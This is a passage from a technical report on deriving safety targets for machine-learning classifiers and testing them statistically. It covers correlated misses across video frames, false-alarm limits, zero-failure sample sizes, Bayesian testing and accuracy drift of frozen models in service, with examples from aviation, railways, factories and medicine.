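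In a third example, the calculation leads engineers to advise against a planned feature, automatic lane changes, because the required failure rate is unrealistically low for the car's sensors. The target is less strict when the driver keeps watching the road. For a lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver, Werling and colleagues give one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate.

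The ISO 26262 tables for exposure, severity and controllability assign the stopped-vehicle hazard to ASIL B, but the standard does not supply these figures. A developer who relied on the ASIL alone would not arrive at one failure in two million encounters.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) consider driverless freight trains on open track. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour (SIL 3), reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They assume that an obstacle appears, or the camera image degrades, twice in 24 hours. The allowed miss rate is therefore 10⁻⁷ / (2/24), or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

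Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that no image classifier of the time had an error probability below 2 percent. At 2 percent, a single classifier would miss 1.7 × 10⁻³ obstacles per hour, about 17,000 times the limit, so they combine several. They restrict the proposal to trains running at up to 120 km/h because, as a longer report from the same group explains, nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for faster trains (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

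### From a runway sign to a single image

Pai analyses an aircraft warning system with a similar target, but he extends the derivation to individual images. A forward-facing camera films the airfield while the aircraft taxis. A frozen neural network checks the images for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Aviation safety analysts rate a malfunction of this alert as minor because the pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign. Minor failures may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour.

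An earlier safety assessment divided this allowance among the parts of the system and gave the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure and allows the detector to miss a sign with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one sign in 5,000.

As a PFD, this would be in the SIL 3 band. But with two signs in an average four-hour flight, it is 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the maximum for SIL 1. Although the target is strict for a classifier, it is lenient for a safety function, and it is acceptable only because the pilots are also looking for the signs.

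The stopping distance limits the detector to 12 images for recognising each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft travels 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and another 20 metres while braking. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for recognising the sign. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at about ten per second.

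The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more. If m is the miss rate per image, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the probability follows from the binomial distribution:

**P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12**

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For a miss rate of 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms add little, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000.

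A per-image recall of 90 percent thus meets the target with a factor of four to spare. The per-image miss rate could rise to about 0.124 before the system missed more than one sign in 5,000. Pai sets the maximum at 0.1 and uses the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 to calculate how many test images a developer needs.

An ordinary classifier with 90 percent recall can be part of a function that succeeds 99.995 percent of the time, without a second camera or a better model.

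### When images fail together

The calculation multiplies 0.1 by itself seven times, which is correct only if the network's failures on different images are independent. But the aircraft takes all 12 images within about 1.2 seconds, while it moves 19 metres towards the same sign in the same light, so a frozen network that fails on one image will probably fail on the next.

Suppose that in one approach in 1,000 the miss rate per image is 0.9 instead of 0.1, because of fog for instance. In those approaches the system misses the sign almost every time. The average miss rate per image barely changes:

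**0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.1008**

The share of missed signs, however, rises from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³, five times the target. Nearly all the missed signs are in the fog, so improving the network in clear weather would not help. To meet the target, such fog would have to occur on fewer than about one approach in 6,700.

Engineers often express this kind of dependence as a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if two images fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the fog example, the coefficient for two images from the same approach is only about 0.007. Even this weak dependence increases the number of missed signs twentyfold, and a developer could easily mistake the coefficient for zero.

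Fog also weakens the justification for the target. Analysts rated a missing alert as minor because the pilots should see the sign anyway, but the detector would fail mainly in fog, when the sign is also harder for the pilots to see and they most need the alert.

Misses can also cluster over shorter periods without any change in the weather. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) give an example from the public KITTI driving dataset. Their laser-based detector follows a black car for some time, loses it for three images in a row, and then finds it again. They blame the distance and the black paint, which absorbs the laser light. They describe detections at nearby moments as highly correlated but do not measure the correlation.

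Pai's example shows what such clusters could do. If misses always came in blocks of three, the 12 images would amount to only four independent attempts. The system would miss the sign if three or four of the blocks failed. With an unchanged miss rate of 0.1, the probability would be

**4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037**

or one sign in 270, about 18 times the target. If all 12 images always succeeded or failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, and the extra images would contribute nothing.

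*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines isolated misses, in which a detector loses an object in one image but finds it in the images before and after. A rule that requires 6 detections out of 12 handles these easily. Developers need to know how many of a detector's misses are isolated and how many come in long runs, but per-image recall doesn't measure this.

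An experiment by Motro and Ghosh offers some indirect evidence on whether a detector's misses are independent. They modified a program that tracks vehicles from image to image so that it allowed for vehicles staying undetectable for a while. This raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 percent with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 percent with a weaker one. The result does not show that misses were independent, because the program already dealt separately with vehicles hidden behind other objects, an obvious cause of long runs of misses.

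Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's assumption of independence. He defends the model with two arguments. First, he uses it only to set the requirements, which meet the safety target by construction. Second, developers must later use realistic image sequences, which include this correlation, to check whether the system meets those requirements.

The second argument is sound. One of Pai's requirements limits the probability of missing a whole sign, and testing that requirement on real approaches could reveal the fog problem if enough of them are foggy. The first argument is weaker because a detector can meet the per-image requirement and still miss too many signs. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and that the derived figures are therefore the tolerable worst case. But in the fog example,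 a detector with practically the same average miss rate does much worse than the random model predicts.

Conversely, a detector that missed exactly every second image would have a recall of only 50 percent but would still confirm every sign, because it would find each one in 6 of the 12 images. A per-image recall of 90 percent is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. It is a reasonable first goal for the team that trains the network, but safety depends on the probability of missing a whole sign.

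Pai adds a requirement that could in principle catch clusters of misses. In a set of 12 images, the detector may miss at most 18.7 percent, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows two misses. A detector with independent misses and exactly 90 percent recall would exceed this limit in about one approach in nine, so the requirement cannot apply to every approach. If it applied to an average instead, it would again fail to catch the misses in fog.

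The freight train example shows how much the miss rate for an obstacle depends on whether errors are independent across images. Gleirscher and colleagues treat each encounter with an obstacle as a single decision, so a classifier with a 2 percent miss rate exceeds the limit by a factor of 17,000. If the train instead took 12 images of each obstacle and used Pai's rule, and the errors were independent, the classifier would miss about one obstacle in a billion, which is less than a thousandth of the same limit. To claim any of this improvement, a developer has to measure how often the classifier misses an obstacle across the whole sequence of images.

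### False alarms as a second target

All these calculations concern only misses, so they would favour a detector that raises the alarm at the slightest suspicion. A second target is needed to limit false alarms. The reason for this limit may be mainly economic in a factory, but on the road it is also a matter of safety, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Werling and colleagues therefore write a separate safety requirement against unnecessary braking, with its own ASIL.

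Besides the network's alarm threshold for each image, developers can adjust the number of detections required for an alert.

In Pai's fault tree, the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers every malfunction of the sign detector, including confirming a sign that does not exist. He derives the requirements for missed signs only and leaves false alarms to future work, acknowledging that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

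To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented figures, suppose the aircraft taxis for ten minutes, passes one sign, and takes about 500 successive sets of 12 images that show no sign. Suppose also that the network misses the sign in 10 percent of the images that show it, wrongly reports a sign in either 5 or 2.5 percent of the other images, and makes errors independently from one image to the next.

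| Detections required | Missed signs per taxi | False alerts per taxi at 5% | False alerts per taxi at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 of 12 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 of 12 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 5 percent false detections, no setting keeps the sum of missed signs and false alerts below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Requiring 6 detections produces too many false alerts, and requiring 7 produces too many of both. With 2.5 percent false detections, requiring 6 detections gives a sum of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the target, but requiring 5 or 7 still fails. The network therefore needs a per-image recall of about 90 percent and a false-detection rate below about 2.7 percent, so a safety case that covers only recall is incomplete.

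The table probably understates the problem, because false detections persist as well. Motro and Ghosh show a detector that repeatedly reports a vehicle beside the road, apparently because a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles stand close together. When they modified their tracking program to allow for persistent false detections, the score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 percent with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 percent with the weaker one. These gains were much larger than those from allowing for persistent misses.

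The network might misclassify a poster or panel beside a taxiway as a No Entry sign. A frozen network could then repeat the error in most of the 12 images and alert one crew after another on that taxiway, however many detections the rule required. Retraining the network or moving the object might fix this.

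## How much testing does a claim of 99 percent need?

A developer can claim a recall above 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence, after 299 independent tests without a miss. A claim of 99.99 percent takes about 30,000 such tests. Images from the same video may not be independent. A video camera records 299 images in ten seconds, but if they all show the same worker in the same pose, they amount to little more than one test.

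### Tests without a miss

A classifier with a true miss rate of p passes n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is 5 percent, a clean result would be a rare stroke of luck for such a classifier, and an even rarer one for a worse classifier. A developer who sees a clean result can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p. The number of tests follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05:

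**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

| Claimed recall | Miss rate below | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For a small miss rate p, the required number of tests n is close to 3 / p, so each additional nine in the claim multiplies the number of tests by ten. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more tests.

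The model in the earlier example overlooked only people crouching behind pallets, who made up 1 percent of visitors. A random sample of 299 visitors has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person. The rule therefore gives the number of visitors a developer has to observe before a blind spot of that size is likely to show up. Running the same 299 recordings again adds no information, because a frozen model will give the same answers.

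A classifier that meets the 99 percent claim can still fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent has a 78 percent chance of failing by missing at least once in 299 trials. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a classifier needs a true miss rate of about 0.035 percent, nearly 30 times lower than the 1 percent the claim allows.

A developer can allow for some misses by running more tests. For the same claim of 99 percent, 473 tests with at most one miss are enough, as are 628 with at most two. The developer has to choose one of these plans in advance. If the developer runs 299 tests, sees one miss and only then extends the series to 473, a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

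### When the test finds misses

Most test sets produce some errors, and the developer then needs an interval for the true rate. Suppose a classifier faces 10,000 independent cases that need a response and misses 42. The measured miss rate m is 0.42 percent, and the usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

**m ± 1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) / n)**

which gives 0.29 to 0.55 percent. The exact binomial calculation, which is safer when errors are few, gives 0.30 to 0.57 percent. The result supports a recall of 99.4 percent and rules out 99.9 percent.

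Only cases that need a response count towards n. The invented camera from the first section was also tested on 10,000 images, but only 200 of them contained a person, and the camera missed the person in 20 of those. The interval for its miss rate is about 6 to 15 percent. The 9,800 images without a person help estimate the false alarm rate, but not the miss rate.

### Why Pai's bound asks for more

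Pai calculates a much larger sample for his runway-sign detector, although he wants only 90 percent recall per image. As the tolerance ε for the difference between the measured and the true miss rate, he takes 0.012, half of the gap between his 10 percent limit and the 12.4 percent that the system could just withstand. He allows a probability δ of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on averages of independent quantities, then requires

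**n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)**

or 26,393 independent samples. The zero-failure rule asks for 29 tests to support the same 90 percent recall.

Much of the difference in sample size arises because Pai wants to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, for a detector that he expects to miss about one image in ten. The zero-failure rule would reject that detector almost every time. Pai's choice to use only half of the gap as the tolerance also quadruples the sample, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. With the full gap, about 6,600 images would be enough.

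The inequality is also conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors, including the one that fluctuates most, in which half of the answers are wrong. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the results fluctuate less, and a normal approximation requires only about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance and confidence. Pai acknowledges that his figure is pessimistic and that such an approximation would lower it.

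Hoeffding's inequality stops being useful at stricter targets. It would require about 1.5 billion samples to measure a miss rate of 0.01 percent to within half its value at the confidence level Pai uses.

Even a test on 26,393 images would support only a claim about single images. The target for the whole system is fewer than one missed sign in 5,000. By the zero-failure rule, supporting that claim takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, or at least 180,000 images at 12 per approach.

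### The University of Bremen's method for obstacle detection

Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen describe two ways to test an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains. The simpler one treats the network as a black box and counts its errors on randomly drawn labelled images. They put the sample needed at about 370,000 images for 99.9 percent confidence and a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. The ordinary sample-size formula for a proportion gives almost the same number if the network misses 4 percent of obstacles, the error rate they consider acceptable for one network in a larger system.

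The researchers are not satisfied with this approach, because it is hard to argue that randomly chosen images are representative without analysing which parts of the network they exercise. Their second approach therefore starts by mathematically analysing the network's layers to sort images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output. Testers then draw images in batches, each large enough to contain at least one image from every known class.

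To find the batch size, the team uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards a collector must buy to complete the set. As the team had no suitable railway data, it invented the inputs. It assumed ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. With three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms for each combination, there are 330 error classes. The assumed error rates are 2 percent for misses and 2 percent for false alarms, so a random image falls into any given error class with a probability of about 0.00012. The expected number of images needed to see every class is

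**(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/330) / 0.00012 ≈ 52,600**

A collector may be unlucky, so the team increased the batch to 90,000 images, which always covered all classes in its simulations. Five batches make 450,000 images. The testers calculate the miss rate in each batch and derive an upper limit from the mean and the spread of the five results:

**upper limit = mean + 7.173 × standard deviation / √5**

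The factor 7.173 comes from Student's t distribution for five results and 99.9 percent confidence. Peleska and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 2.09 percent from a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points.

The team had not yet tested a trained network, so that figure is an assumed miss rate of 2 percent plus a margin. The margin may also be somewhat too small. With independent draws at a miss rate of 2 percent, the standard deviation between batches would typically be 0.047 percentage points, almost twice the value in the example, which would raise the upper limit to about 2.15 percent.

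The method also estimates how common an undiscovered class of errors could be. In the simulations, all five batches would have revealed a class that made up one image in 10,000, but one batch contained no example of a class that made up one in 100,000. Peleska and colleagues conclude that any class still hidden after a clean campaign can account for at most about one image in 100,000, which they consider acceptable. This limit is close to what the zero-failure rule gives for 450,000 images, so analysing the network's layers has not reduced the number of images needed to find rare errors.

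Whether one in 100,000 is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. It adds little to a known miss rate of 2 percent. But if an obstacle or degraded image appears twice a day, the team's SIL 3 target allows only about 1.2 missed obstacles in a million. If one obstacle in 100,000 were of a kind that every network on the train missed, the system would exceed that limit about eightfold.

In an earlier paper from the same group, Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a far more impressive figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour for a system of three modules with two channels each. They assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles and that all six err independently, so they raise 0.04 to the sixth power and multiply the result by the rate of two events a day. Confirming the result directly would require testing the complete system on more than 700 million obstacles. The group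 proposes testing for independence by comparing which pixels led each channel to its answer, and retraining the network if the two channels rely on related pixels.

### Which tests count

All these formulas assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations the classifier will meet in use. The Bremen researchers could not satisfy this condition in 2023, when no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed. They expected to need a lot of data augmentation, which creates images by altering existing ones. Augmented images can reveal weaknesses, but testing the network on a thousand altered images of one fallen tree does not show how it will respond to a different one.

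Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, doubt that developers can ever collect a test set that covers all real situations. They propose searching deliberately for difficult cases instead. The tester chooses a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather, light and object size the images cover. The tester then adds images where coverage is poor and checks whether the classifier does worse on the new images. In their two trials, on stop signs and railway tracks, measured performance fell as intended.

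Such a search is a good way to find faults, but the resulting error rate is too high to serve as an estimate for normal use. To correct this, a developer can test each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs, as with the valve faults in the calculation of diagnostic coverage. This multiplies the number of tests. To show 99 percent recall in each of 20 combinations of posture and lighting, a developer needs 20 × 299, or 5,980, tests without a miss.

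Independence fails most obviously with video, as with the runway signs. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016), a paper on obstacle avoidance, gives an extreme example in which a robot with 95 percent recall per image takes 30 images of an obstacle. The probability of missing it in all 30 is 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ if the errors are independent, but 1.8 × 10⁻³ if each answer tends to repeat the previous one.

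The same dependence shrinks a test set. If N images come from clips of k images each, and errors within a clip have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about as much as

**N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)**

independent ones. Suppose a developer films 1,000 people entering a danger zone, with 300 images per entry, and the classifier makes no mistakes:

| Correlation within a clip | Equivalent independent images | Miss rate below (95% confidence) |
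|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | about 9,700 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The developer cannot measure the correlation from a test without misses, so the prudent choice is the last row, which counts each entry once. Even that count may be too high if the same 20 workers made all 1,000 entries.

Tests of bearing diagnosis support much weaker claims when independent bearings are counted instead of recordings. If a classifier recognised all five of the Ottawa dataset's bearings with a given fault, the result would support only a miss rate below 45 percent for new bearings, however many recordings it had processed. Zou and colleagues' 2 misses among 2,478 samples would support a miss rate below 0.26 percent only if the samples were independent.

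The labels must also be correct, because the uncertainty that wrong labels cause does not shrink as the sample grows.

Finally, developers must not use the test set to choose or improve the model. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent passes the 299 tests by luck 5 percent of the time. If a team tries 14 such versions with unrelated errors, at least one will pass about 51 percent of the time. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent by the number of versions, which raises the requirement to 561 tests. This correction works only if all 14 versions exist before the test. Once engineers look at the misses and retrain the model to avoid them, they need new test data.

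### The dispute over statistical testing of software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly show that software has a very low failure rate, as did Littlewood and Strigini. To show that software meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a developer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. For image classifiers, Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that showing an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ samples.

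A clean record also predicts less than one might expect. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the miss rate and considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After n tests without a miss, the probability that the next n will also be free of misses is

**(n + 1) / (2n + 1)**

or about one half. A thousand successes in a row therefore leave only an even chance of another thousand.

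These objections have little force for claims between 90 and 99.99 percent, which need tens of thousands of tests at most. Machine-learning classifiers also have fewer alternatives to statistical testing. An assessor who distrusts statistics can use code review and proof for ordinary software, but Ladkin points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. He says that statistical techniques could in theory be used for such software, although they are controversial.

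Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to the sceptics that combines tests with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to state how likely every possible miss rate is before testing begins, and hardly anyone can justify such a detailed belief. The conservative version asks for one statement, for example that the miss rate is below ε with probability θ. Of all the detailed beliefs that fit the statement, it then uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. In that worst case, the miss rate is either exactly ε or just above the limit p that the developer wants to claim. After n tests without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most p is

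**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)**

The following figures are for a claim of 99 percent recall at 95 percent confidence, when the initial belief concerns a miss rate below 0.01 percent:

| Initial confidence | Tests without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

Compared with the zero-failure rule, an assessor with good prior evidence can therefore save three quarters of the tests, while an undecided one needs about as many. The initial belief must be about a stricter limit than the claim. If ε equals p, the two powers in the formula cancel and the confidence stays at θ, however many tests the classifier passes.

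The method's weak point is the source of the initial confidence. For a conventional program, an assessor might base it on the developer's record and the rigour of the process, but there is much less experience with networks. A single miss also reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because in the worst case the favourable part of the assessor's belief referred only to a perfect classifier, which the miss rules out. To continue, the assessor has to state a more detailed belief.

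Work on machine learning has begun to combine evidence similarly. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) describe a framework by Dong and colleagues that adds robustness checks to the statistical evidence and uses both in a safety argument. According to Pai, the framework draws on the operational profile and the probability of failure on demand. Chen and colleagues object that engineers must set up and validate the framework's reliability models by hand, which may not be practical for a large system with many trained components.

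### Which claims a developer can afford

How long the test takes depends on how quickly independent demands accumulate. A developer can stage them by sending people into the danger zone one after another, or run the camera in a working factory for a trial period, alongside a light curtain that still protects the workers and records every entry. The table assumes one staged entry a minute for eight hours a day, or one real entry an hour around the clock.

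| Claimed recall | Entries without a miss | Staged | Observed in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | half an hour | just over a day |
| 99% | 299 | 5 hours | 12 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6 working days | 4 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 62 working days | 3.4 years |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 624 working days | 34 years |

Staged entries are faster to collect, but the developer must vary the people, clothing, postures and light enough to make the entries independent, and then argue that the mixture resembles real use. Real entries already have the right mixture, at least for the factory where they were recorded.

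Almost any developer can afford to test a claim of 90 or 99 percent. Testing a claim of 99.9 percent takes planning, but a single company can do it. For 99.99 percent, the developer needs either several comparable sites or a long programme of staged tests. Ten such sites would collect the necessary entries in about four months. This is affordable for a product sold in large numbers if the claim is an overall average. A separate claim of 99.99 percent for each of 20 hazardous situations would require about 600,000 entries, which few developers could afford.

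The classifier's recall may be a greater obstacle than the amount of testing. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting all 29,956 entries, the classifier would need a true recall of about 99.9996 percent per entry.

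## What happens to a frozen model's accuracy in service?

A frozen model's recall can fall when its surroundings change. In a hospital study that followed four unchanged models for 18 to 24 months, all four scored lower than in their validation tests, though one declined only slightly. An eye-screening system in India performed about as well over four and a half years of use as in earlier trials. Both results come from medicine, where a later diagnosis or an expert can show whether the model was right. Comparable long-term data on machine safety functions are scarce.

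### What freezing gains and costs

The factory runs the same version of a frozen model that developers tested. If they supported a recall above 99 percent with 299 tests without a miss, that result still applies a year later, as long as people use the danger zone in the same way. Each further entry into the zone under those conditions adds to the same record, and a manufacturer with 100 identical cameras at similar sites can pool the records from all of them.

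Engineers can also reproduce a failure. If the camera stored the image in which the model missed a worker, they can run that image through a copy of the model, see the same miss, and later check whether a repair worked. The copy needs the same software libraries and type of processor, because small differences in rounding can change a borderline result.

The drawback is that a known error recurs whenever its trigger does. Suppose 500 factories use a camera that never recognises people crouching behind pallets, and someone crouches there once a month in each factory. After the first accident report, the cameras will keep missing 500 people a month until the manufacturer releases a new version. Until then, the manufacturer has to rely on measures outside the model, such as telling customers to keep pallets out of the zone.

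A frozen model also cannot adapt when conditions change. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that inputs come from the same distribution. According to the National Academies, methods built on this assumption break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

### How accuracy falls while the model stays the same

The simplest reason a frozen model's accuracy changes in service is that some conditions become more or less common. Suppose a camera has a recall of 99.5 percent by day and 95 percent at night, and an average of one person enters the zone each hour.

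| Share of entries at night | Overall recall | Miss rate | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.05% | 0.95% | 83 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 201 |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 438 |

If the factory adds a night shift and the share of night entries rises from 10 to 40 percent, misses increase by a factor of about 2.4. Longer winter nights could raise the share above 11 percent, which is already enough to bring recall below the claimed 99 percent.

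Developers can plan for this change if they have measured recall separately for day and night. They then only need to count entries by time of day and recalculate the average. They can't do this for a condition the tests didn't include.

Data drift is a change in the inputs, and a new mix of day and night is a mild form of it. As a further example, TR 5469 mentions a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts its readings. The sensor in an earlier example read 0 on average for an empty zone and 6 for an occupied one, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 missed 0.13 percent of people. If the replacement reads 1 lower throughout, an occupied zone averages 5, and the miss rate becomes

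**Φ(3 − 5) ≈ 2.3%**

or 17 times as high. False alarms fall at the same time, from 0.13 to 0.003 percent. The operators would notice only that the machine stops less often, and they might well prefer the new sensor.

Where retraining is not feasible, TR 5469 suggests building the model to estimate a correction from the inputs. Here, the device could measure the empty zone every morning, find an average of −1 instead of 0, and add 1 to each reading without changing the model's frozen parameters.

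Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In TR 5469's example, a model uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may come to a machine, and someone later makes the machine faster. If people approach at 1.6 metres per second and the original machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, they must stay at least 0.8 metres away. If the faster machine takes 0.75 seconds to stop, the minimum distance grows to 1.2 metres. An operator one metre away produces the same sensor reading as before, so the model still classifies that distance as safe, although it no longer is.

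Checking the readings would not reveal the problem, because they have not changed. The factory has to make sure that whoever raises the machine's speed knows the classifier depends on that speed.

### Studies of models over months and years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models' parameters, inputs or alarm thresholds during the study. The data cover between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions per model. AUROC, the measure used for the bearing models, here shows how well each model ranks patients by risk.

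| What the model predicts | AUROC in validation | AUROC in first six months | AUROC later | Calibration slope in validation | Calibration slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 82% | 81% | 78% | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 80% | 79% | 75% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 84% | 83% | 82% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 86% | 83% | 79% | 1.03 | 0.89 |

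The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. If the slope and intercept come from one regression, as is usual, then when the first model later predicted a 2 percent risk of intensive care, the actual risk was about 4 percent, and when it predicted 50 percent, the actual risk was about 41 percent.

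Calibration got worse before AUROC did. In the first six months, the calibration slopes of the first two models fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while their AUROC dropped by only one percentage point. Calibration matters for safety functions because they compare a score with a fixed threshold. With the replacement sensor, every reading falls by the same amount, so misses rise 17-fold but AUROC does not change, and a team that monitored only AUROC would not detect the problem.

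Some of the decline since validation may be due to overly optimistic validation results. Comparing the first six months with the later period avoids this problem and still shows a drop of one to four points. The diagnostic model's confidence intervals overlap, so its ability to rank patients may not have declined.

The models' warnings may also have affected their scores, a problem Kopanitsa acknowledges for outcome data in general. If a warning leads to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, that useful warning counts as a false alarm. The study has a single author and the four systems are anonymous, so its results are hard to check independently.

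For all four models, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing, whereas shifts in patient demographics had no clear effect. In the first two models, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished documentation. A classifier that uses a factory camera might decline similarly if the camera drops frames or its lens gets dirty, even if the workers and their habits stay the same.

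*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable case. Google's system, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, had screened more than 600,000 patients. The researchers drew about 400 images at random roughly every quarter from 2019 to 2023, and three eye doctors graded each one. In this sample of 4,537 patients, the system recognised 97.0 percent of severe cases (95 percent interval: 92.6 to 99.2 percent). It detected sight-threatening disease about as well as in earlier studies.

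The software graded the four severe cases too low but still high enough for a referral, so all 146 patients with severe disease received one. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a referral miss rate below about 2 percent. The sample includes only images on which the three doctors reached agreement, which may have excluded some difficult ones. Brant and colleagues also combine all the years and do not say whether the software stayed the same, so the average could hide a temporary decline.

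One study compared a system's accuracy across two screenings of the same group of patients, held within two years in a Thai programme. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0 to 90.1 percent, nearly doubling the miss rate, while specificity barely changed. One possible reason is that the first screening sent the obvious cases to treatment and left newer, fainter damage for the second. The drop would then reflect a change in the patients rather than in image quality.

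Outside medicine, the speed of decline varies widely. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) tested models on FMoW, a set of satellite images sorted by land use. A model with ordinary fine-tuning stayed acceptable for 5.1 years on average, and significant drift appeared only after about six. The average may be too low, because the data ended before some versions had declined. Another model was more accurate at first but declined sooner, so a developer who selects a model by its initial accuracy may choose one that stays acceptable for less time.

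Detectors of malicious web addresses lose accuracy much faster. *DRIFT* (2026) examined three models that recognise addresses generated by malware. Their miss rates rose sharply with the number of years since training, and models trained on 2023 data declined within one or two years. This is probably a poor guide to safety functions, because malware writers change their methods to escape detection and factory workers do not.

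*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, describes declining accuracy as a potential risk, not a universal or inevitable event. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse, but warns against applying that percentage to pathology. Treating decline as a risk fits the evidence better than assuming that every model decays. Inputs nearly always change, as the National Academies say, but whether recall suffers depends on which inputs change and how close they are to the model's threshold.

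### Why a decline is hard to see

A false alarm stops the machine, and someone has to restart it. A miss usually leaves no trace, because the system recorded an empty zone and the worker walked away unhurt. If one miss in 1,000 led to an injury, the night shift from the earlier example would raise a factory's rate from one injury in 12 years to one in five years, and nobody could recognise that change from a few years of accident reports.

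To detect the misses, the operator needs another source of correct answers. A light curtain could record every entry, but a curtain that reliable could also stop the machine, and the factory might not need the camera. A manufacturer could instead keep curtains at a few sample sites and compare their records with the cameras' outputs. This would reveal a general decline in accuracy, but not a problem confined to sites without curtains.

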